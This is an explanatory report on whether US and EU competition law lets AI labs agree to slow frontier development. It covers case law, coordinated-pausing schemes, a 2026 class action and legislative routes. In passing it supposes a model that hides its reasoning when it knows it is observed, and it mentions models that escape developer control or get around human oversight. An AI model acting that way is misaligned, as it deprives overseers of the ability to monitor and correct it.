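Some types of agreement are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without hearing the justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less. A limit on output is "naked" if it does not serve some larger joint project that benefits customers. If three labs agreed to release no more than one model a year each, a court that saw this as a naked limit would ask only whether they had agreed. The government can prosecute such agreements as crimes, and individuals can face up to ten years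 in prison.

Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court set out its three steps. The challenger must show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market, for example through higher prices or worse products. The defendants may then show that it also benefits competition. If they succeed, the challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

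Michael Carrier (2009), a law professor at Rutgers, found in *The Rule of Reason* that challengers failed at the first step in 97% of the rule-of-reason cases that courts decided between 1999 and 2009. The law firm Holland & Knight therefore considers the choice between the two rules decisive for pacing agreements.

A limit on output can escape per se treatment if it is "ancillary", meaning secondary to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. Suppose several labs build a shared test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. If they also agree to hold back each new model for the week the test takes, a court might accept the delay as part of the project. It would be less likely to accept a six-month delay.

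### Whether safety can be a defence

Three Supreme Court cases suggest that the labs could not defend a slowdown simply by showing that it made people safer.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether this was true. As Felstead recalls, it called the argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and said that exempting potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

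The labs similarly argue that competing on speed tempts each of them to cut corners, so less competition would be safer. Under this precedent a judge may not ask whether competition is good or bad for an industry, because Congress has already decided that question. But the Court accepted that ethical norms can sometimes regulate and promote competition, and said that the engineers could ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

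In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court held a limit on output unlawful even after considering the justifications for it. The association that runs US college sports had restricted how many football games its members could show on television. The Court called limits on price and output "the paradigmatic examples" of what the Sherman Act was meant to prohibit, but it still applied the rule of reason, because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some limits. The association argued, among other things, that televised games would draw spectators away from stadiums. The Court replied that the law does not protect a product from competition on the ground that it might fail to attract buyers.

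The labs would find it hard to use the sports exception, because two teams need common rules to play a match but a lab can build a model without its rivals. They could argue that safe frontier AI is a product no lab can supply alone. This accurately describes the collective action problem, but it is also close to the engineers' argument about safe buildings, which the Supreme Court rejected.

In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held a boycott by lawyers illegal per se, though it did not dispute their argument that better pay would bring better representation. About 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended people too poor to pay, had agreed in 1983 to take no new cases until the city raised their fees, which were $30 an hour for work in court and $20 for work outside it. Within about two weeks the city gave in and paid $35 for both. The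 Court compared per se rules to speed limits, which apply even to a driver who could safely go faster.

The lawyers also argued that they had been petitioning the government, which is lawful even when competitors do it together. The Court answered that they were free to lobby for higher fees but not to jointly stop work until fees rose. Labs can therefore jointly ask Congress for a mandatory waiting period, but they would risk a lawsuit if they agreed to start waiting in order to persuade Congress.

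The Court has maintained this position. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), it unanimously rejected the NCAA's claim that its social aims entitled it to a more lenient standard, and told the association to take such arguments to Congress.

Two other decisions help the labs a little. Nine leading universities had agreed to offer the same financial aid to any student admitted by more than one of them. The government sued, and only the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) went to trial. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), an appeals court applied the rule of reason and told the trial judge to take seriously MIT's claim that the agreement opened the universities to poorer students. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court asked for a closer look at a professional association's restrictions on advertising, partly because patients find it hard to judge the quality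 of dental care. Customers of AI companies know even less about how a lab conducts its research.

Antitrust specialists disagree about how far the law allows companies to cooperate on AI safety. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of unnamed experts by a business lobby, one respondent thought that ordinary rule of reason analysis could handle legitimate cooperation on safety. Another thought that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably stops courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, and warned that a judge who did so for AI could hardly refuse to consider other social aims.

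The most promising argument for such an agreement is that safety benefits the market itself. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements which prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. Suppose that a slowdown made AI products 2% less valuable to buyers but made a disaster that would halve the market five percentage points less likely. On average, buyers would lose 2% and gain 2.5%. The argument is sound in principle, but the labs would need evidence for the five-point reduction, and experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. The doctrine also requires the slowdown to serve a joint project, so it would not cover an agreement that consisted only of a slowdown.

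### Two cases about carmakers

The closest precedents on restraining research come from the car industry. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had conspired to remove competition in developing and installing equipment to control air pollution. They had agreed to share their patents, and the government said they had also coordinated dates so that no carmaker would fit a device before the others.

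One alleged agreement among carmakers was to keep exhaust controls off cars sold in California until the 1967 models. After California approved devices from outside suppliers in 1964, the carmakers managed to fit their own to the 1966 models. Outsiders could similarly reveal that the leading AI labs were moving slowly.

The "smog case" never went to trial, so no judge decided whether an agreement to delay research is illegal per se. The companies settled in October 1969 through a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, and did not admit wrongdoing. They promised not to act together to restrain the development of pollution controls, and to license the patents without charge. The case still shows that the government believed companies must compete on development dates.

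The European Commission went further in July 2021. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty on competition prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and specifically mentions those that "limit or control" technical development. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had held regular technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. Diesel engines emit harmful nitrogen oxides, and injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust removes most of them. A bigger tank lets a car use more AdBlue between refills.

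From 2009 to 2014 the companies coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel between refills. They also shared estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. The Commission concluded that each had assured the others that it would not clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although all had the technology to do so. It fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because this was the first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development.

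The Commission objected to only part of what the engineers had discussed. It told the companies that they could standardise the AdBlue filler neck, discuss the quality of the liquid and develop dosing software together. They could cooperate on making the technology work, but they could not agree on how much of it to give customers.

### Whether the opposite purpose would matter

In both cases the companies agreed to do less for the environment, while the labs would be agreeing to do more for safety. That difference matters morally and would make a prosecutor less inclined to bring the case, but it is less clear whether it changes the legal result.

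The carmakers' alleged agreements limited a benefit, since no company was to clean its exhaust better than the others. A 60-day waiting period sets a minimum delay, and any lab may wait longer. But it also limits how fast labs can move, and customers value faster progress towards more capable models. Clubic reports that Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns that labs could be accused of quality-fixing if they jointly agreed not to deploy safety measures. Quality-fixing means that competitors agree not to improve their products. An agreement not to build a more capable model fits that description at least as well.

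The smog litigation also shows that competition law gives little protection to bystanders. Farmers sued the carmakers over crops damaged by the pollution, but in 1973 a federal appeals court held that they could not recover damages under the antitrust laws, because their injury lay outside the market in which the carmakers had allegedly conspired. A court that sees harm to bystanders as outside the law's purpose may also be unwilling to count benefits to them in an agreement's favour, although that is a separate legal question.

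European law also gives good intentions little weight at first. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice considered a plan by Irish beef processors to cut their capacity by about a quarter, when the industry had far more than it needed. The court held that an agreement can have the object of restricting competition even if it also pursues legitimate aims. Companies can then defend it only under the third paragraph of Article 101, which allows agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions and leave substantial competition in place.

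The European Commission has accepted an agreement to produce less for the sake of a public benefit. In 1999 it approved a pact among washing machine makers, who together had more than 90% of European sales, to stop making and importing the least efficient machines. Buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills. The Commission also calculated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines.

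The washing machine agreement is probably the best precedent for the labs, because the companies were pursuing a public good and the Commission counted benefits that reached everyone. AI safety fits this reasoning in one respect, since the people a slowdown would protect include nearly all of the labs' customers. But the Commission could measure electricity savings in kilowatt-hours, and each buyer would see them on a bill. The washing machine makers also remained free to compete on price, design and the efficiency of the better machines, whereas labs compete mostly on capability. The last condition of the exception would be especially hard for a pact among all the leading labs to meet.

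All the leading US labs sell in Europe, so an agreement among them would need to satisfy both US and EU competition law. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

### Versions of a coordinated pause

The way a lab commits to pausing matters as much as its reason for doing so. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023), proposes a scheme in which developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If one of OpenAI's models could break into corporate networks unaided, for example, OpenAI would pause certain research and tell the other developers, who would pause similar work. The developers would then study the capability and work out safeguards. Each would resume only when its models met agreed safety thresholds.

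Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ in what makes the developers pause. Felstead assessed how risky they would be under Section 1.

| Version | What makes a lab pause | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | A contract with an auditor that also tests its rivals | Easier to defend, but one lab's failed test can still stop another's work |
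| Pausing agreement | A promise to the other labs | High risk of per se illegality |
| Legal requirement | A statute or regulator | The problem largely disappears |

The first version is safe only if each lab decides alone. A conditional pledge is harder to classify. If a lab says it will slow down once three named rivals do, it is inviting them to act together. If they accept, the exchange looks much like the one with the film distributors. Regulators can also act against an invitation that nobody accepts. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, told investors on a public call that it would stop trying to win back market share and would raise its prices, depending on how its only rival responded. The rival did not accept, but in 2006 the FTC treated the statement as an unlawful invitation to collude, and Valassis settled. Making the offer in public did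 not protect Valassis, though the comparison with Anthropic's statement of June 2026 is loose because that statement named no rivals and did not concern prices.

When labs share an auditor, the wording of their contracts matters. If each lab promises to pause only when its own model fails, its output does not depend on its rivals, and the contracts resemble those of companies that use the same safety inspector. If Anthropic must also pause when OpenAI's model fails, the auditor is passing on a promise that the two labs could not safely make to each other directly. US courts have condemned cartels that competitors organised through a common supplier or customer. They look for evidence that each competitor joined because it expected the others to, and a shared auditor exists to give labs that assurance.

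Felstead's most important point is that the features that would make a pause work (commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection) also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A signed commitment removes the need to infer an agreement from the labs' parallel behaviour. Rivals learn when to stop from notices of failed tests. A monthly statement that every lab has kept its waiting period is a record that competitors were checking on one another, which independent companies would have no reason to do. A deposit suggests that each lab expected the others to be tempted to compete.

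A lab could lower its legal risk by leaving these features out, but it would then have to trust the others to comply. If an agreement needs penalties to survive, labs can hardly remove that risk by drafting it loosely. They would need legal protection, such as a statutory exemption, clearance from the authorities or a legal duty to pause.

A court might treat a monitored AI pause triggered by a failed test more leniently than these precedents suggest because, as Felstead notes, the dangers are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But a lab's general counsel has to decide before any court does, and the lab might face years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who need not follow a lenient federal policy. According to Felstead, this discourages even cooperation that would eventually survive in court.

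### Rules about how research is done

Labs might reduce the legal risk by agreeing on how they do research without limiting its speed. For example, they could agree that a named person must approve every change to the method for training a frontier model. If one lab employs 10 qualified reviewers and another employs 50, the second can approve changes faster. The labs would still compete on speed, and each would have a reason to find better ways for people to understand research. If they agreed to a 60-day wait instead, no lab could move faster than the wait allows.

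Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes an agreement to slow capability development together from one to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable. John Bergmayer, legal director of the consumer group Public Knowledge, told reporters that the labs had put themselves in a difficult position with their wording, according to Clubic. He thinks they could have presented the work as developing safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect.

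In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court explained that private safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure prevents members with a commercial interest from biasing the result. The case concerned a fire-safety association whose electrical code many US states and cities had written into law. When the association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring, makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join it and vote the proposal down. The Court held that the steel makers could be liable. An approval rule written by independent experts would therefore stand a better chance in court than one that three labs negotiated in private, which is another reason for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI to be independent of its founders.

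A rule about method can still be unlawful, however. After a poor harvest in 1961 made durum wheat scarce, US pasta makers agreed through their trade association to use a blend containing only 50% durum. The agreement did not limit how much pasta each could make. In *National Macaroni Manufacturers Association v. FTC* (1965), an appeals court upheld a finding that they had unlawfully fixed prices, because they had jointly cut demand for durum to hold its price down. Courts therefore look at a rule's effect on competition as well as what it regulates. If labs agreed on an approval rule and their internal messages showed that they had chosen it to slow everyone down by a third, a court could treat it like any other agreement to slow down.

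By the same reasoning, the other rules proposed for AI research vary in risk. A ceiling on perplexity would be an agreement not to make a product better than a certain standard, which is close to quality-fixing. A cap on computing power resembles a quota on a raw material. A limit on how much research AI may lead falls in between, because it concerns method but also bars a lab from fully using its most productive researchers.

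A human approval rule is easier to defend than a rule about speed, and it comes closer to what human direction requires. But dates are easier to check than judgement, so labs would want to add a fixed waiting period, which is a rule about speed and raises the same legal problem. They could instead require each review to cover a list of questions, with no minimum length. A lab with enough good reviewers could then finish in two days, but a lab could also claim to have finished a review when it had not.

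An approval rule would also need a justification that a court would accept. The labs could argue that customers want models that people understand, cannot check this understanding for themselves, and benefit when every lab gives the same assurance. The labs would then be claiming that the rule improves competition, whereas the engineers had argued for less of it. Evidence that customers care whether people understand the models would strengthen the argument.

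### The lawsuit of September 2026

A court in California may be the first to apply this law to the pacing of AI. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of Elon Musk's xAI) in *Buist v. Anthropic*. The four pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok and want to represent all paying subscribers to these services in the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They ask for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

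They allege that the four companies breached Section 1 by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this lowers the value of a subscription. They do not claim that the companies' fears about safety are false. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption, but they object to the "shortcut" of collective restraint.

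The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. It also cites the employees' July letter as a sign that the coordination began months earlier. According to Stan, the complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes.

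The plaintiffs emphasize three statements. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs read the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as a sign of intent.

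This reading is possible, but a careful lawyer would recommend asking about the law whether or not a plan was legal. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more, because it shows direct contact between rivals, which the phone company case lacked. The companies could reply that those weeks of work concerned the planned standards body, not the speed of research.

The claims in the complaint are unproven, and the reported rulings so far concern procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which is private dispute resolution outside the courts. The plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In mid-November a federal judge refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The case was still a proposed class action at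 that point, so the court had not yet allowed the four plaintiffs to represent other subscribers.

The companies' most obvious defence is that they never agreed to slow down. The other leaders endorsed Amodei's essay without promising any particular pace, and OpenAI says that when it paused training, it did not know whether its rivals were taking comparable precautions. The lawsuit gives labs a reason to keep their restraint separate from their rivals', even though linking the two could help them influence those rivals.

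The companies could also deny that anyone was harmed. Anthropic kept releasing models after the essay, and METR's estimate that the company's progress has sped up would help the defence. The plaintiffs would have to show that progress would have been faster still without an agreement. OpenAI's pause in training and Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run may help them do so, but each company attributed its decision to its own safety and security concerns. Courts also protect joint lobbying, which should cover the employees' letter asking the US government to act.

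If the court found an agreement, the choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason would matter most. Under the per se rule, the plaintiffs would have to prove only that the agreement injured them and by how much, not that it harmed competition. Under the rule of reason, they would have to define a market and show that the four companies could harm competition in it even with Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developers as rivals.

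Even when trebled, the damages might be modest. Suppose 50 million subscribers each pay $240 a year and a slowdown made each subscription worth 2% less. The loss would be $240 million a year, and the award for one year would be $720 million, about four days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. But a slowdown that made subscriptions worth 20% less for two years would bring an award of $14.4 billion. Under US law each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole sum and cannot make the others pay their share, so the smallest defendant could owe damages to the customers of the largest.

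An injunction would be a greater danger to labs considering a pacing agreement, since it could forbid the coordination they wanted. If the judge let the case proceed, the plaintiffs could also demand internal messages. Those would reveal more about what the companies had agreed than any public statement, and could help either side.

On 12 November a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). They argue that the companies have no realistic way to prevent the catastrophes that the companies' own executives predict. Four of the five are also defending a suit in another court that accuses them of agreeing to slow down. If the nonprofits won, obeying the court's order to stop would not be a conspiracy.

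## Ways to make an agreement lawful and binding

Labs that want to join a pacing agreement without breaking competition law have six routes. They can start the first two themselves, but the others need the antitrust agencies, the president or Congress. The table lists the routes roughly from the weakest protection to the strongest.

| Route | Who must act | Who could still bring a case | Progress by early December 2026 |
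|---|---|---|---|
| Share safety work but set the pace separately | The labs | Anyone, though with a weak case | Partly under way in the Frontier Model Forum |
| Register a joint research project | The labs | Anyone, but for single damages | No lab has announced a filing on pacing |
| Review letter or new guidance | Justice Department or FTC | Customers, states, foreign authorities | Officials were considering guidance in September |
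| Defense Production Act agreement | The president and the attorney general | Foreign authorities | In use for munitions and nuclear energy, not AI |
| Exemption | Congress | Foreign authorities, and states unless the law covers them | Senators once had a text in the defence bill |
| A law that binds every lab | Congress | Nobody, for obeying it | Several bills, none passed |

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more legal room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. That is probably right, but labs have much less room to agree on how fast they develop AI.

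### Sharing safety work

Labs can exchange test methods, vulnerabilities and incident reports while each decides alone when to train and release its models. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thinks this needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

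If Anthropic finds that a new model hides its reasoning when it knows someone is reading, Anthropic can send OpenAI the test that exposed this. It should not add that it will therefore delay its next training run until March, because rivals compete on such dates. Mondaq treats release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation as legally riskier topics. It advises companies to define each project narrowly, keep their decisions independent and check whether the project shuts anyone out.

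Shared evidence could still slow the labs down. If four labs read the same alarming result and each stops for its own reasons, they have not made an agreement, though plaintiffs may claim they have. But no lab can count on the others to stop, so the collective action problem remains.

### Registering a joint research project

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research and production, and since 2004 it has also covered standards bodies. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, even if the plaintiff sues under state law. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses rather than triple that amount. In the earlier example of subscribers who lose $240 million a year, the labs would owe that sum plus interest and legal fees, not $720 million. The notice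 names the members and describes the project's aims, and the agencies publish it.

However, the act's definition of a joint venture excludes any agreement that restricts members' other research and development, unless the restriction is reasonably needed to stop someone misusing the venture's confidential information.

Three labs could therefore register a project to build better tests of whether people can monitor a model, and bar members from training models on one another's confidential test data. A clause barring members from training a more capable model until the tests are ready would restrict each lab's own research without protecting any secrets, so the act would not cover it. The labs would again face triple damages and possibly the per se rule. Holland & Knight describes the act's protection as partial, and there is almost none for a limit on the speed of members' own research.

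The rules for standards bodies are not much more help. To qualify, a body has to be open, balance different interests, allow appeals and work by consensus. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could try to meet these conditions, but the act protects only the body, not the companies that take part.

### Clearance from the antitrust agencies

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Such a letter would suit a rule that a named person must approve changes to training methods, since the labs could explain exactly what they would and would not coordinate. But the department can change its mind, and its letter doesn't bind customers, state attorneys general or the European Commission. Courts may find the agencies'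 view persuasive but don't have to follow it.

General guidance would help companies that do not want to ask the agencies before acting. From 2000 the agencies had guidelines on collaborations between competitors, with "safety zones" in which they would normally not sue. One zone covered groups with no more than 20% of a market, and another covered research projects that left at least three comparable rivals outside. Neither applied to agreements that are illegal per se.

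The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, which FTC chair Andrew Ferguson says "left millions of businesses in the dark". According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until May, but had not issued a replacement as of that summer. The International Center for Law & Economics proposed in its submission a safety zone for research collaborations whose members hold up to 25% of a market. This would not help a pacing agreement, which works only if it covers nearly all the companies at the frontier.

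The agencies could also update their 2014 statement that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, said in September that the administration was considering this. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that he complained that no frontier lab had asked for a meeting, although several of their leaders had called for an exemption. By 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators, but they were asking for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). No agency has announced a review letter on pacing.

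Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed in November opposed a formal exemption, and many of them wanted guidance or a review letter. One argued that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can fix a law. That flexibility is a drawback for labs, because new officials could withdraw the guidance halfway through a two-year agreement.

### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

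Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, lets the president invite competitors to make voluntary agreements for national defence. Participants get a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including those under state law, as long as they follow the agreement's terms and do not set out to violate antitrust law. A president could use Section 708 for AI without waiting for Congress.

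According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, an agreement made through this process takes effect only if the attorney general, after consulting the FTC chair, finds that it is necessary for a defence objective and that no less restrictive option would achieve that objective. The government ordinarily publishes the terms and holds meetings in public, but it can close meetings to protect secrets. The attorney general reports on each agreement to Congress and the president every year. Agreements lapse after five years unless the government renews them.

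President Trump has used the section twice in his second term, to expand munitions production and nuclear energy. Both agreements aim to increase production, while a pacing agreement would require the government to find that slower progress serves national defence. Trump has said that the United States will not slow AI down, so his attorney general is unlikely to make that finding. An agreement to protect model weights from theft would fit the law better and would help preserve the US lead that any slowdown depends on.

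A pacing agreement under section 708 would also be voluntary. Meta could decline to join, and a member could leave. No published court decision has tested the limits of the defence, so a lab's lawyers could not be sure what it covers.

### An exemption from Congress

The waiver that Amodei requested in September would cover only certain conversations about safety. It would let labs discuss a 60-day wait, but would not protect them if they agreed to one. For stronger forms of coordination, he suggested "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

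Congress has granted narrow exemptions from antitrust law before. A 2006 pandemic law lets companies that develop vaccines and treatments meet under the health secretary's supervision and make agreements that the attorney general approves. In 2015, Congress let companies share information about cyber threats under a law set to expire after about ten years. A similar law could cover specific rules for AI labs, such as a waiting period, and protect the labs from both state and federal antitrust claims.

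Such a law would help make an agreement binding as well as lawful, because courts generally do not enforce contracts that break competition law. But Congress would only be permitting an agreement, so labs that preferred to race could stay out. And the European Commission could still investigate the labs that joined.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, before further negotiations. In late November, lawmakers still hoped to pass the bill by the end of the year, and no such exemption is yet in force. The idea has met resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

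### Amodei's five principles

Felstead notes that a law imposing the same rule on every lab removes the need for an agreement, and with it most of the antitrust risk.

In November, Amodei offered "an early outline" of such a law. His five principles, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises them, are:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally.
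- **Testing and auditing.** Independent testers examine the models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside reviewers get employee-like access to each lab.
- **Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.** Labs might wait 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to develop its successors.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Companies must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

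The third principle is stricter than the White House accord, whose auditors check only whether a company's controls work as intended. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, Amodei also wants evaluators to judge whether the controls are adequate.

The first and fourth principles are the most relevant to human direction, because they apply to what a lab does before it releases anything. Amodei says the speed limit would keep people "in the loop" of AI development. But the outline as summarised does not require a person to choose the research questions or judge the answers, so Congress would have to add that requirement.

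Amodei does not want a federal law to replace state rules. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

This fits poorly with the draft bill that Anthropic had already shared with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The government could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed letting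 the government block models for a fourth kind of risk as well, automated R&D that speeds up the other three. Under the draft as Baker Botts describes it, the government could not stop a lab merely because AI ran its research.

Other critics, including AI safety experts cited by Common Dreams, argue that even the November outline is too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control.

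### Laws that already apply inside the labs

Some existing laws reach the internal use of AI models, but they mainly require labs to assess and disclose risks.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of these risks. A lab could let AI agents run all its research and still comply if it described its safeguards truthfully and followed them.

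New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York amended it to follow California's law closely, so it probably treats internal use similarly. Amodei groups both with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, under which developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. The public can learn through such laws that a lab has handed its research to AI, but the laws don't require the lab to return that research to human direction.

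The EU's AI Act is harder to interpret. It regulates companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, and exempts research and development before that point. A lab could therefore argue that the act does not cover research use of a model it never released. But the act's preamble says that the most capable models should always be subject to the relevant duties. The act's code of practice asks developers to consider whether a model can automate AI research when they assess its risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, while Meta refused. Even if these rules cover unreleased models, they would require a lab to assess and reduce the risks of AI-run research but would not reserve any decision for a person.

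The AI Futures Project believes that Washington could already require US companies to slow down. A reader of its blog objected that no law allows this. The June order against Anthropic suggests that the government can at least interrupt a lab. The order relied on export controls that also covered Mythos 5, and the government lifted them by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of both parties questioned the order's legal basis, and a software company sued. The order concerned public access, so it is weak evidence that the government could control how a lab uses a model in its own research.

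### Whether Congress will act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, in the House in July. It would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside verification (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). These duties resemble Amodei's first two principles but do not include a speed limit.

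An earlier draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on building AI models. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would instead set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws at least as protective (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Two other July bills would create a testing framework for frontier models and require developers to be able to shut down the most powerful ones (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

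Amodei published his principles for AI rules five weeks before Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress, which may improve the principles' chances of becoming law (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). With every member voting, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so with 259 and 56 seats Democrats would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

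Trump's own legislative framework, published in March, asks Congress to override burdensome state AI laws and opposes a new federal body to regulate AI, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. An existing department such as Commerce could administer a waiting period, but Trump would still have to accept a limit on speed.

States could act first, either by requiring a pause by law or by shielding a private agreement from federal antitrust claims. To shield an agreement, a state must clearly adopt the policy and actively supervise the companies. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused this protection to North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, because the state had not supervised the board's campaign against cheaper teeth-whitening services. A state that left supervision to a body run by the labs would probably fail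 too. The Justice Department also has a task force that challenges state AI laws.

### Capture, cartels and small firms

Critics of both exemptions and legislation suspect that the leading labs want rules that keep competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Ferguson said in September 2026 that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

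The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the fullest case that a shared slowdown would benefit the leading AI companies. It argues that racing is expensive, and that slowing down together would let the leaders cut their spending without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them. Costly rules would stop start-ups from catching up, and coordination with China could restrain the cheap open models that threaten the leaders' prices.

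The magazine compares Amodei's plan with the railway cartels of the nineteenth century, which wanted published rates so that members could not cheat by offering secret discounts. Amodei similarly wants evaluators to verify what labs do. The comparison is fair to that extent, because the same monitoring can support a price cartel or a safety rule.

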